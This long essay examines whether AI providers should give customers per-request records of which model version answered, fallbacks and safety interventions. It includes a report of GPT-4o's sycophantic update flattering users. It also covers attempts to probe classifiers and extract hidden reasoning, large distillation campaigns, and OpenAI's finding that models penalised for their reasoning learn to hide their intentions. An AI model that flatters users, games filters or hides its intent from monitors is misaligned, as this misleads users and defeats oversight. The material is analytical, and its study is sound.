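Anthropic now documents more than its row in the table shows, including the marker for a fallback within a single call and the field for the region. Either Anthropic added these after April or Schmalbach's survey missed them. The marker and the field would both fit into his schema, but a customer still has to gather them from different parts of the response.

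According to its public changelog, OpenAI added a capacity tier called "ultrafast" for GPT-6.1 Sol on 8 October 2026. The schema could record this without revision because its tier field accepts any text. Its effort field accepts only a fixed list of levels, so a new level would have to go under `provider_extensions` until somebody updated the schema.

The changelog also gives the dates on which the alias `chat-latest` moved, but OpenAI's 24 November entry has no version number. A customer who saved the time of each request can tell whether the alias moved between two requests, but she can't identify the versions, and she can't be sure about requests made on the day of a move.

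Developers have wanted this information for some time. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked when the alias `gpt-4o` began pointing to the 6 August 2024 version. A reply listed the version behind each alias, but not when the switch happened. If every saved response had included the resolved version, the developer could have found the date in their own records.

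### Seven real faults

Schmalbach suggests checking whether receipts would have made public incidents easier to detect, explain or reproduce. Three incidents suit this test because the companies explained in detail what had gone wrong. They involved seven faults in total. A full receipt would have shown a change for two of the seven, both times in an optional field, so a receipt with only the ten required fields would have shown no change for any of them.

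In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

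The model's name in the menu stayed the same. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A receipt with the resolved version would have shown users that their model had changed between Wednesday and Friday. During the rollback, when some people had the old version and others the new one, it would also have shown which version each person had.

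The receipt would not have shown that the new version was worse. OpenAI's own tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good before release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Users would still have had to notice the flattery, but the receipt could have saved them from wondering whether they were imagining it.

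The record would not have shown the Sunday night repair, because the schema has no field for the system prompt. Anyone comparing a conversation from Saturday with one from early Monday would have found the same model version but different behaviour.

The provider also needs a version name to put in the field. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about another GPT-4o update that spring, for which the only release notes were a single tweet. OpenAI updated the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` in its API immediately and said that a dated version would follow in the coming weeks. Until then, customers had no dated name for the version they were using.

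OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates from then on. Its release notes for 28 May 2026, for example, contain a separate entry for an update to GPT-5.5 Instant. A public notice like this gives ordinary users much of the information a version field would, as long as the update reaches everyone at about the same time.

**Anthropic's infrastructure faults.** The three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 are a harder test. *Model output quality* (2025), a page of Anthropic's status notices, dates the longest, a routing error, from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater effect from 29 August. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's technical account, explains in a condensed copy that the service was sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens of input.

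At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests among its servers, and the 16% peak came two days later. Once a request went to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

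A route receipt would not have caught this routing error. Sonnet 4 was both the model requested and the model that answered, and no fallback occurred. The schema has a field for whether the input came close to the size limit, but none for the kind of server. Schmalbach deliberately excludes server details, as part of the infrastructure that providers may keep private.

Of the other two faults, one was the misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips. It sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. It affected Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. The other fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It sometimes removed the most probable candidate when Claude chose its next token, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The receipts for the good answer and the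 bad one would have been identical in every field.

Receipts could still have helped a little. If a customer's answers got worse while the version, effort and fallback fields stayed the same, she could stop examining those settings and report the problem with some confidence. When complaints increased on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change, because it had no clear way to link online reports to infrastructure changes. The request ID would have been especially useful here, because if each complaint had included one, engineers could have looked up which servers the unhappy customers had in common.

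A provider could go further by assigning each group of servers an arbitrary code, putting the code in `provider_extensions` and changing the codes from time to time. Customers would learn nothing about the hardware, but they could see, for example, that most of their bad answers came from one group. This would have worked well for the routing error but less well for the compiler fault, which came and went on the same machines.

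Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, gives the end date of each of the three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code. The lower effort setting stayed in place until 7 April, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning until 10 April, and the extra line in the system prompt until 20 April. The API was unaffected.

The drop in effort is the second of the two faults a receipt could have shown. Claude Code sends an effort level to the API with each request, so the receipt's effort field would have changed from "high" to "medium" on 4 March. But the schema also allows the value "provider_default", and a receipt with that value would have looked the same before and after the change, because the users were on the default both times.

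Anthropic explained this change in a message in the product, and after complaints it added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector. Most users still stayed on medium, and Anthropic restored the higher setting after more of them objected. A label may not be enough, because people who have seen a setting may still not connect it with a bad answer three weeks later. A stored record would have been more useful to someone comparing an old session with a new one.

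The bug that discarded reasoning came from a change meant to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour idle, Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The receipt would probably not have revealed the bug. The API received a request to drop old reasoning and carried it out. The schema doesn't define whether a deliberate deletion counts as truncated input, and the API would most likely have recorded "false". An ordinary usage log would have been more informative, because the bug also stopped the service from reusing text it had already processed, and the count of reused tokens would have fallen sharply. Anthropic thinks the lost reuse is why some users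 reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. The schema has no place for that count outside `provider_extensions`.

The new line in the system prompt capped the text between tool uses and limited most final answers to 100 words. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a problem. It found a 3% drop on one test only after it ran a broader set, removing one line of the prompt at a time. A receipt based on the schema would not have shown this change or OpenAI's Sunday night repair. Adding a version number for the system prompt would fix that without revealing any of the instructions. This is probably the easiest addition to make to the schema, and it would have revealed changes in two of the three incidents.

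Records would also have given users evidence for their complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses to their complaints. These users had only their impressions, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from the normal variation in feedback. A user who could show that her effort level had changed on 4 March would have been much harder to dismiss.

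The sample of seven faults is small and skewed towards faults that were difficult to find, because companies rarely write long explanations of faults that anyone could have read off a log. Receipts may do much better on everyday problems such as an unnoticed fallback or a capacity downgrade. To find out, Schmalbach proposes that researchers send fixed prompts to moving aliases over time and record when the version changes, or provoke fallbacks, where the provider's terms allow it, and check whether the response shows them.

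### What the record costs

Storage is the smallest expense. The Northstar record is roughly a thousand characters long, so a service with a million requests a day would add about a gigabyte of records daily, before compression. The work around the record costs more, because somebody has to set up the logs and the rules for access and retention, collect facts from systems that different teams run, design the display, and train support staff to use it. Schmalbach replies that many of the pieces already exist. That is true for a large provider, but much less so for a small company that runs an open model with vLLM and would have to build the record from its own logs.

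Too much detail gets in users' way. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't care about the capacity tier, and Schmalbach worries that too many labels would make a product seem "anxious, bureaucratic, or broken". He would show a few short labels that users can expand, such as "web search used" or "model updated since previous answer", and leave the rest in the logs. A user who never opens the record can still benefit from it if a support agent can read it.

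Privacy is harder, because even a record without conversation text can be revealing. The times of requests show when a person was working, and the names of retrieved files can show that a lawyer has been reading about a particular merger. Keeping the record longer makes it more useful in a dispute but also more damaging if it leaks. The schema has a field for the retention class, from "ephemeral" to "audit_hold", but Schmalbach doesn't specify how long each class lasts.

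Strict privacy rules can also make faults harder to investigate. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its privacy controls slowed the search for the infrastructure faults. Its engineers had limited access to conversations, particularly those that users hadn't reported as feedback, so they couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce. With a separate route record, engineers could compare the routes of thousands of requests without reading what anyone had written, and ask for access to a conversation only when the routes suggested a problem.

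Finally, a provider could produce records mainly for show. Schmalbach concedes that a company can publish a great deal of metadata and still make poor routing choices. A provider might attach a receipt to every answer and cite the receipts as evidence of its accountability, even if the customer never reads them. Using the records regularly gives some protection, because a customer who counts fallbacks each month, or compares the versions in her receipts with the version she tested, will soon notice if the fields are mostly "unknown". She won't notice if they are false.

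## Testing a provider's reasons for secrecy

A blank field in a record might keep a dangerous detail from attackers or only an embarrassing one from customers. Schmalbach would let providers withhold several kinds of detail, but he describes no case in which disclosing any of them did harm. Events since 2024 provide evidence for some of the reasons providers give, but others still have little support beyond common sense.

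### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier typically scores a request or answer and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. If the service revealed the scores, someone with a forbidden request could see whether each change of wording brought it closer to passing. A plain refusal is much less informative, because a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, while a score with three decimal places carries up to about ten. A request to Anthropic's API has seven possible results, since it can pass, fail in one of five named categories, or fail with no category. The result therefore carries at most 2.8 bits, most of them about the subject of the request, which the writer already knew.

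Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk of what they call gaming only if four conditions all hold. The system must judge people by imperfect stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure. The disclosed information must concern something people can change, and changing it must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also improve someone's result without making her more deserving of it.

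They had decisions about people in mind, such as loans, where the conditions often don't hold. An applicant can't change her age, and if she pays off her debts, she really is a better risk. A classifier that screens chatbot requests is easier to game, because it judges harm from the wording, which a user can easily change without making the purpose any less harmful. All four conditions therefore hold for scores and thresholds, but not for the bare fact that a classifier intervened, because users can't learn from it what to change.

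Some reactions to disclosure are useful. If a classifier wrongly flags a security engineer's request, she might add that she is testing her own company's server. Cofone and Strandburg would count this as correcting an error, and she can do it only if she knows what kind of rule her request triggered.

There is evidence that people adapt to filters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. The safeguards stopped the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the few approaches that had worked. Keeping thresholds secret didn't prevent this search, but it forced the lab to search on Anthropic's own service, where the company could watch it and close accounts.

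### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about the system except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers, and it is the standard objection to keeping a design secret. By this standard, a filter that stops working once people know how it works is a poor filter.

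The principle suits ciphers because the key is separate from the design. A key is short, random and easy to replace. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, and an attacker can't tell when a guess is nearly correct.

A classifier has no equivalent of a key, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, all of which are part of the design. The threshold is a single value that the provider can change, like a key, but an attacker can narrow it down by trial and error because near misses help. Classifiers also make mistakes however well the provider guards them. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Some harmful requests will always score below the threshold, and anyone with a copy of the classifier could search for them in private for as long as they liked.

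So the principle applies to only some facts about a classifier. A provider should assume that attackers know the filter exists, which subjects it covers and roughly how such filters work, and should be able to state these facts openly. Anthropic does this to some extent, explaining that its biological classifier is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons and that it deliberately lets some advanced research through. The weights, scores and exact thresholds can stay secret, because publishing them would let attackers practise unobserved.

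Even there, secrecy mostly delays attackers, and a provider needs other defences. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and requires some users to verify their identity. It also charges for certain refusals, even when the model has produced no output, to raise the cost of large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic says it applies these charges only in categories where it measures few false positives.

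One of the campaigns in the report suggests that a good filter can still work when attackers know about it. The Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up after the safeguards spoiled its attempts, and that its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought their safeguards were weaker. The switch also shows a risk in publishing how many harmful requests each model's filter misses, since attackers could use the figures to choose a target. Publishing how many harmless requests each filter blocks would help them less.

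### Infrastructure

If a provider disclosed the layout of its servers, the backups that take over when something fails, and the spare capacity at each point, an attacker could use this information to target the weakest part and try to take the service offline. An attacker could also try to force a fallback to a model with weaker safeguards.

These worries are reasonable, and most security teams would share them, but Schmalbach cites no incident to support them. Anthropic's report includes some evidence that hiding a system's layout is becoming less effective. It describes criminals who use AI to make sense of unfamiliar systems, and concludes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable. In one case, attackers started with a single stolen developer token (a kind of digital pass) and controlled the victim's whole cloud environment about three hours later. Anthropic was writing about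 the victims' systems, not its own, but the point applies to any provider. An attacker with such tools has less need of a published layout, so a provider that relies on keeping its layout secret is taking a bigger risk than it used to.

The need to protect infrastructure justifies withholding server names, network maps, spare capacity and the order in which backups take over. It doesn't justify withholding the region, at least where a contract restricts which regions may be used, because a region is too large to help anyone find a server. It also doesn't justify hiding that a request went to a second model because the first was full, since providers already announce outages on public status pages.

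Large collections of records need more care than single records. A customer with a million receipts could chart fallbacks by the hour and estimate when the service runs short of capacity. She may well need that chart to run her own product, but the provider would have a fair reason not to publish a chart for the whole service.

The security reason for secrecy also weakens with time. When Anthropic explained its 2025 faults, it named the makes of chip involved and described how it had changed the way it distributed requests among its servers. It had already fixed the faults, so an attacker could do less with the details. Providers could often release information about infrastructure after a few months instead of keeping it secret permanently.

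### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

Providers usually hide a model's reasoning text, although it may be the best evidence of why an answer went wrong.

When OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, it decided to show users only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It explains monitoring in the most detail. If the reasoning is readable and faithful to what the model is doing, the company can check it for signs that the model is, for example, manipulating a user. This requires the model to write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train it to follow company policies there. Without that training, the reasoning may break the policies, and OpenAI didn't want users to see that.

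OpenAI later reported evidence for the first half of this argument, finding that when developers directly penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and carry on misbehaving. This is a reason not to use training to change the reasoning text, and only indirectly a reason not to show it. A company could show the raw text with a warning, though complaints about the contents would presumably tempt it to clean up the text. The argument doesn't apply to letting an auditor read the text, because that doesn't require anyone to retrain the model.

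OpenAI said much less about competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning. As a developer who builds on these models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide the reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. At the time, outsiders had few figures for judging how serious the competitive risk was.

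### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distil Claude without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was running, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic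 Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

Anthropic's September report names seven companies and gives these figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
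| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they don't show which company was most active on a typical day. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

Anthropic produced these counts itself and has an interest in the outcome. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was asking the government for protection, and that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The US government has since backed the general accusation. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI jointly warned about distillation by Chinese companies. Their advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's report, and lists OpenAI, Google and xAI models among the targets.

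The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying of one group of models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the group includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. A count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copying improved the other company's model. Still, the campaigns are good evidence that competitors want the reasoning text. Anthropic says that Alibaba's campaign, the largest it has measured, specifically targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

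They are much weaker evidence that facts about the route should be hidden. The companies collected millions of answers without needing a record of how the service produced them. A record could help them in one way, by letting them discard answers from a weaker fallback model. But Anthropic already names the answering model in each response, so it seems to consider that risk acceptable.

OpenAI and Anthropic now give customers summaries of their models' reasoning. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning in its API, but lets software carry it from one turn of a conversation to the next in encrypted form. Anthropic says it summarises Claude's reasoning because a summary is less useful for training another model. It also refuses requests to write the reasoning out in full.

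That refusal can affect honest developers. Anthropic's documentation warns that a prompt may trigger it just by asking for a "reasoning" field in a form, and this is one of the categories of refusal that customers pay for. The developer can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. But the provider's own system determines what a short explanation includes, which is a weakness for someone investigating a bad answer and one that Busuioc and colleagues found in explanations generally.

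### Training recipes and routing formulas

A training recipe covers how a company chose its data, what it rewarded and the order of its training steps. It could save a competitor a lot of time and money. Nobody needs the recipe to find out which model answered a question, so a route record can leave it out without harming the customer.

Routing formulas are a more doubtful case. Cofone and Strandburg argue that trade secrecy benefits society only if disclosure would let competitors copy an innovation before its developer had recovered the investment. Developers often have other ways to recover it, such as being first to market. They also note that companies sometimes build a system from data they collected cheaply as a by-product of other business. Competitors who can't get that data can't copy the system, even if it wasn't expensive to develop. Cofone and Strandburg are writing about systems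 that make decisions about people, but their point could also apply to a router that a provider trains on its own traffic.

Much about routing is also already public. Schmalbach cites FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, two published methods for sending easier questions to cheaper models. LLMRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark he also cites, found that many routing methods perform about equally well, and that several recent ones, including commercial routers, don't reliably beat a simple baseline. A provider may still have a better formula than the ones in the benchmark. But calling its router proprietary doesn't show that the formula is valuable, so the provider needs to give some evidence for that claim.

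### Other people's privacy and contracts

Privacy is the least controversial reason for secrecy, because the information belongs to somebody other than the provider. Requests to chatbots contain names, medical details, passwords and business plans. Anthropic says that Xiaomi ran saved conversations with Xiaomi's own models through Claude to make training data, and that these conversations included personal and company information from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages.

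Protecting users' privacy justifies withholding other people's requests and the records attached to them, but not withholding the record of a person's own request from that person. Privacy can also be a reason to withhold facts that would be harmless to disclose on technical grounds. If an employer can see that an employee triggered a filter for biological harm at 11 p.m., the entry reveals nothing about the filter but may reveal a good deal about the employee, who may only have been helping a child with homework.

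Contracts are a weaker reason for secrecy because the provider chose to sign them. A provider may have promised a cloud company not to reveal prices, or a supplier not to reveal its name, and breaking such a promise could be costly. But if a confidentiality clause were always a sufficient reason, any company could avoid disclosure by signing one with its suppliers. Customers can address this in advance by requiring disclosure in their own contracts. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who points out that governments can do this with AI suppliers.

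### What the law counts as a trade secret

The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than "confidential information", though providers often use the term for everything they keep confidential. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers business, scientific and technical information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

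The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive's preamble excludes trivial information.

A router formula probably meets both definitions. It is technical, the provider can restrict it to a few engineers, and a competitor might save money by using it. The benchmark results cast some doubt on its value, but potential value is enough under the US Act, so a formula doesn't have to be the best available to qualify.

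A provider will rarely have a good reason to keep a version number secret. Providers publish version numbers in their documentation, and customers type them into their own software. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a request went to the version dated 18 April. An unreleased version is an exception, because its name could reveal a product that the company hasn't announced.

The fact that one request fell back to another model has little commercial value either, and a provider that reports it to customers who are free to repeat it is hardly keeping it secret. But the rate of fallbacks across the whole service could show a competitor where the provider is short of capacity, so a provider that shared it with nobody would have a reasonable claim to secrecy. Under both definitions, a collection of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact in it is not.

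A provider may have to disclose information even if it meets the definition of a trade secret. Trade secret law mainly protects a company against people who take or leak its information improperly. The EU directive leaves in force other laws that require companies to reveal trade secrets in the public interest. The US Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected crime. Both laws generally allow competitors to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, though providers try to limit this by contract. ChatGPT's terms, for example, forbid reverse engineering.

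### Does saying that it happened reveal how it works?

Most of these reasons are about protecting how a system works, but most fields in a route record state only that something happened. When a provider refuses to disclose a field, the customer can therefore ask whether saying that something happened would reveal how the system works. The table applies this question to six facts.

| Fact | Does it reveal how? | Why |
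|---|---|---|
| The version dated 18 April answered | No, unless the version is unreleased | A date reveals nothing about how the company trained the model. |
| A second model answered because the first was full | No, for one request | The limit and the choice of backup stay hidden. Totals for the whole service could reveal capacity. |
| A filter for cyber harm refused the request | Very little | The user knows the subject of her own request. |
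| The model used 4,000 tokens of reasoning | No | The number shows how much it wrote but none of the text. |
| The request scored 0.81 and the threshold is 0.80 | Yes | An attacker could measure the effect of each change. |
| The service altered the answer because it suspected distillation | Yes | The distiller would learn that the provider had noticed, and could throw the answer away. |

The last row is the hardest case because merely disclosing that a response was altered causes the harm. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers, so that the copied answers are less useful. This works only if the distiller doesn't notice, and an honest record would reveal the change.

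But the provider may mistake a legitimate customer for a distiller. A university group that sends thousands of similar questions to test a model could look like one, and it would then publish results based on answers the provider had deliberately made worse. In February Anthropic said it was developing countermeasures that wouldn't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but any detector will make some mistakes. The secrecy also may not last, since the agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such defences.

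A provider could avoid the problem by openly refusing suspicious requests instead of secretly altering its answers. Anthropic says that when it is confident a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. An open refusal alerts the distiller, but it also lets an innocent researcher know that something is wrong and complain. If a provider does alter answers secretly, its reason for not telling users doesn't apply to an auditor, who could check how often it altered answers for innocent users.

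The question doesn't work when the reason for secrecy is privacy. The 11 p.m. entry about biological harm passes it easily, but the employee would still have good reason to object to her employer reading the entry.

### When a good reason covers something else

A provider can use a valid reason for secrecy to hide something the reason doesn't cover. Cofone and Strandburg quote two other legal scholars, Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who found that companies learn to label embarrassing information a trade secret because this can delay or silence demands for it. They also describe New York City's school admissions lottery, which relies partly on random numbers. Officials have kept the process from parents, citing trade secrecy and the risk of gaming. Some parts of it may well be open to gaming, but parents can't influence the random numbers, so that risk doesn't justify keeping the numbers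 secret.

When buyers can't judge quality, secrecy can protect a bad product as well as a good one, because customers don't know enough to leave. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products that are hard to value even after use, such as some car repairs, and Cofone and Strandburg put many AI decision systems in this group. For example, a legal-software company may not discover for months that its summaries leave out exceptions.

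Cost-cutting is harder to judge, since saving money is one of the main purposes of routing. FrugalGPT matched the performance of a strong model at a much lower cost in some settings, and a customer has no reason to object to that. But she does if the provider protects its margins by sending more of her requests to a cheaper model and her answers get worse. In either case, the provider could truthfully say that its routing formula is confidential. The customer only needs to know which model answered and how much effort it used, and the formula's confidentiality doesn't justify withholding those facts.

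Providers can also present action against competitors as a safety measure. Anthropic has a separate refusal category, `frontier_llm`, for requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which its commercial terms restrict. It warns that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category. The refusal has the same form as one for biological harm, but a researcher can tell from the category that a business rule caused it. If Anthropic reported it under "general harms", she might think that her work was dangerous. The accurate label reveals very little about the provider here, because the restriction is already in its terms.

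The most serious example in the 2026 reports concerns which company's model was answering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, displayed the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says one user was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained internal code and working passwords for several firms' systems. Moonshot might have described its choice of model as proprietary routing, but the engineer needed to know that the passwords were going to an American company, not how Moonshot chose the model.

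## Telling users when a safety system has changed the answer

Moonshot's customer got another company's model for business reasons. A provider has a better argument for not telling users when a safety system replaces or alters an answer, because a notice to honest users also reaches the people the system is meant to stop.

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse openly, pass the request to another model and tell the user, or have the same model give a worse answer without telling the user.

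| Option | What an ordinary user learns | What an honest researcher learns | What a bad actor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse openly | She got no answer, and perhaps which rule she ran into | This result is missing, and she can appeal | This wording failed, so another might work |
| Switch models openly | A different model answered | Which answers to rerun or leave out | The same as after a refusal |
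| Weaken the answer silently | Nothing | Nothing, and she may publish a result that the filter spoiled | Little, unless they test the answer |

An attacker learns about as much from an open refusal as from an open switch to a weaker model. Switching still gives honest users a usable answer, but it gives attackers one too, so it makes sense only where the weaker model's help isn't dangerous. Anthropic decides this separately for each model and subject, so it sends some flagged requests to a weaker model and refuses others.

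The disputes over ChatGPT and Codex concerned something in between. OpenAI switched models and left users to find out for themselves.

### ChatGPT, September 2025

In September 2025, people complained about the answers they were getting from GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing what he called a safety routing system (statement reproduced by Willison, 28 September 2025). When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care. It chose a model for each message, and any switch was temporary. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

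A user won't think to ask about a switch unless she already suspects one. Even if she asks, the answer may mislead her, because the system chooses a model separately for each message. Suppose she writes about her father's death, gets a reply that sounds unlike the earlier ones, and asks which model is active. Her question isn't emotional, so the system may already have returned to the default model. A truthful answer would then lead her to think that the default model also wrote the reply about her father's death. Turley didn't address this case.

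Attackers were hardly a reason for secrecy here, since the system was meant to give people more careful answers. A better reason is that a label such as "sensitive topic detected" could upset someone who is already in distress. Turley didn't give this reason, and it wouldn't rule out every kind of notice. A small model name under each reply would have shown users the switch without describing their state of mind.

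### Codex, February 2026

Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced new safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that people doing security work "may be impacted" while the company adjusted its classifiers. Developers could not have guessed from that phrase that they might get a different model.

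A week later a paying user noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logging and posted an excerpt on the forum Hacker News, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The model field of a response from that evening contained `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, a version about two months old.

A participant in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted the company's explanation that it was rerouting some users away from the newer model because of its cybersecurity checks. Those users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI was already rerouting users when it said it planned to add notices throughout Codex "to make users aware that they are being rerouted".

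Some of those users had done nothing to attract suspicion. In a Hacker News thread that usefulposter started, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag people wrongly and that the company seemed to have fixed it, though this account is second-hand. A later comment under the original post, apparently by the same user, reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification.

The incident is good evidence for recording the resolved version. That one field gave the user evidence to show other people, instead of just a vague impression. But the field is of little use if nobody knows to look at it. OpenAI kept the switch mainly from ordinary developers, not from attackers, who are more likely than most customers to read detailed logs.

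At the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) still advised developers who thought OpenAI had flagged them by mistake to run a command that sends a harmless test request and inspect the model field. This would reveal a model switch that applied to every request from the account, but it could miss one that depended on the wording of a particular prompt.

### What Anthropic announced about Claude Fable 5

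Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners, but more safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic said Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic wrote that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic said that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

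The 319-page system card contained a fourth area. It concerned requests aimed at developing frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure for training them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic replaced the original passage two days later, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved a long excerpt. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would make Fable less effective instead, and it named three methods:

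- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a service can then apply to selected requests.

None of these methods changes the model's name, so the log field that exposed the switch in Codex would have correctly contained `claude-fable-5`. Anthropic expected little effect on other behaviour, and thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the card's assurance that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests".

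Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still includes a short account of the method, explaining that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic discusses under model welfare as apparent distress. It found no increase in such distress with the version it launched. The failures also matter to users because they suggest it is hard to weaken a model in one narrow respect without damaging its other work.

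Anthropic had published the subject, methods and expected reach of the hidden limit, but it did not tell users when the limit had affected a particular answer. A customer who read only the launch post would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic announced every intervention.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That average is little guide to the effect on those organisations, because Anthropic didn't publish their share of all requests. Assuming they accounted for all the affected requests, the limit would have affected 3% of their requests if they sent 1% of the total, or 30% if they sent 0.1%.

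### The case for hiding the limit

Anthropic defended its choice in a statement from its developer account, which Willison (2026) copied into a second post, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

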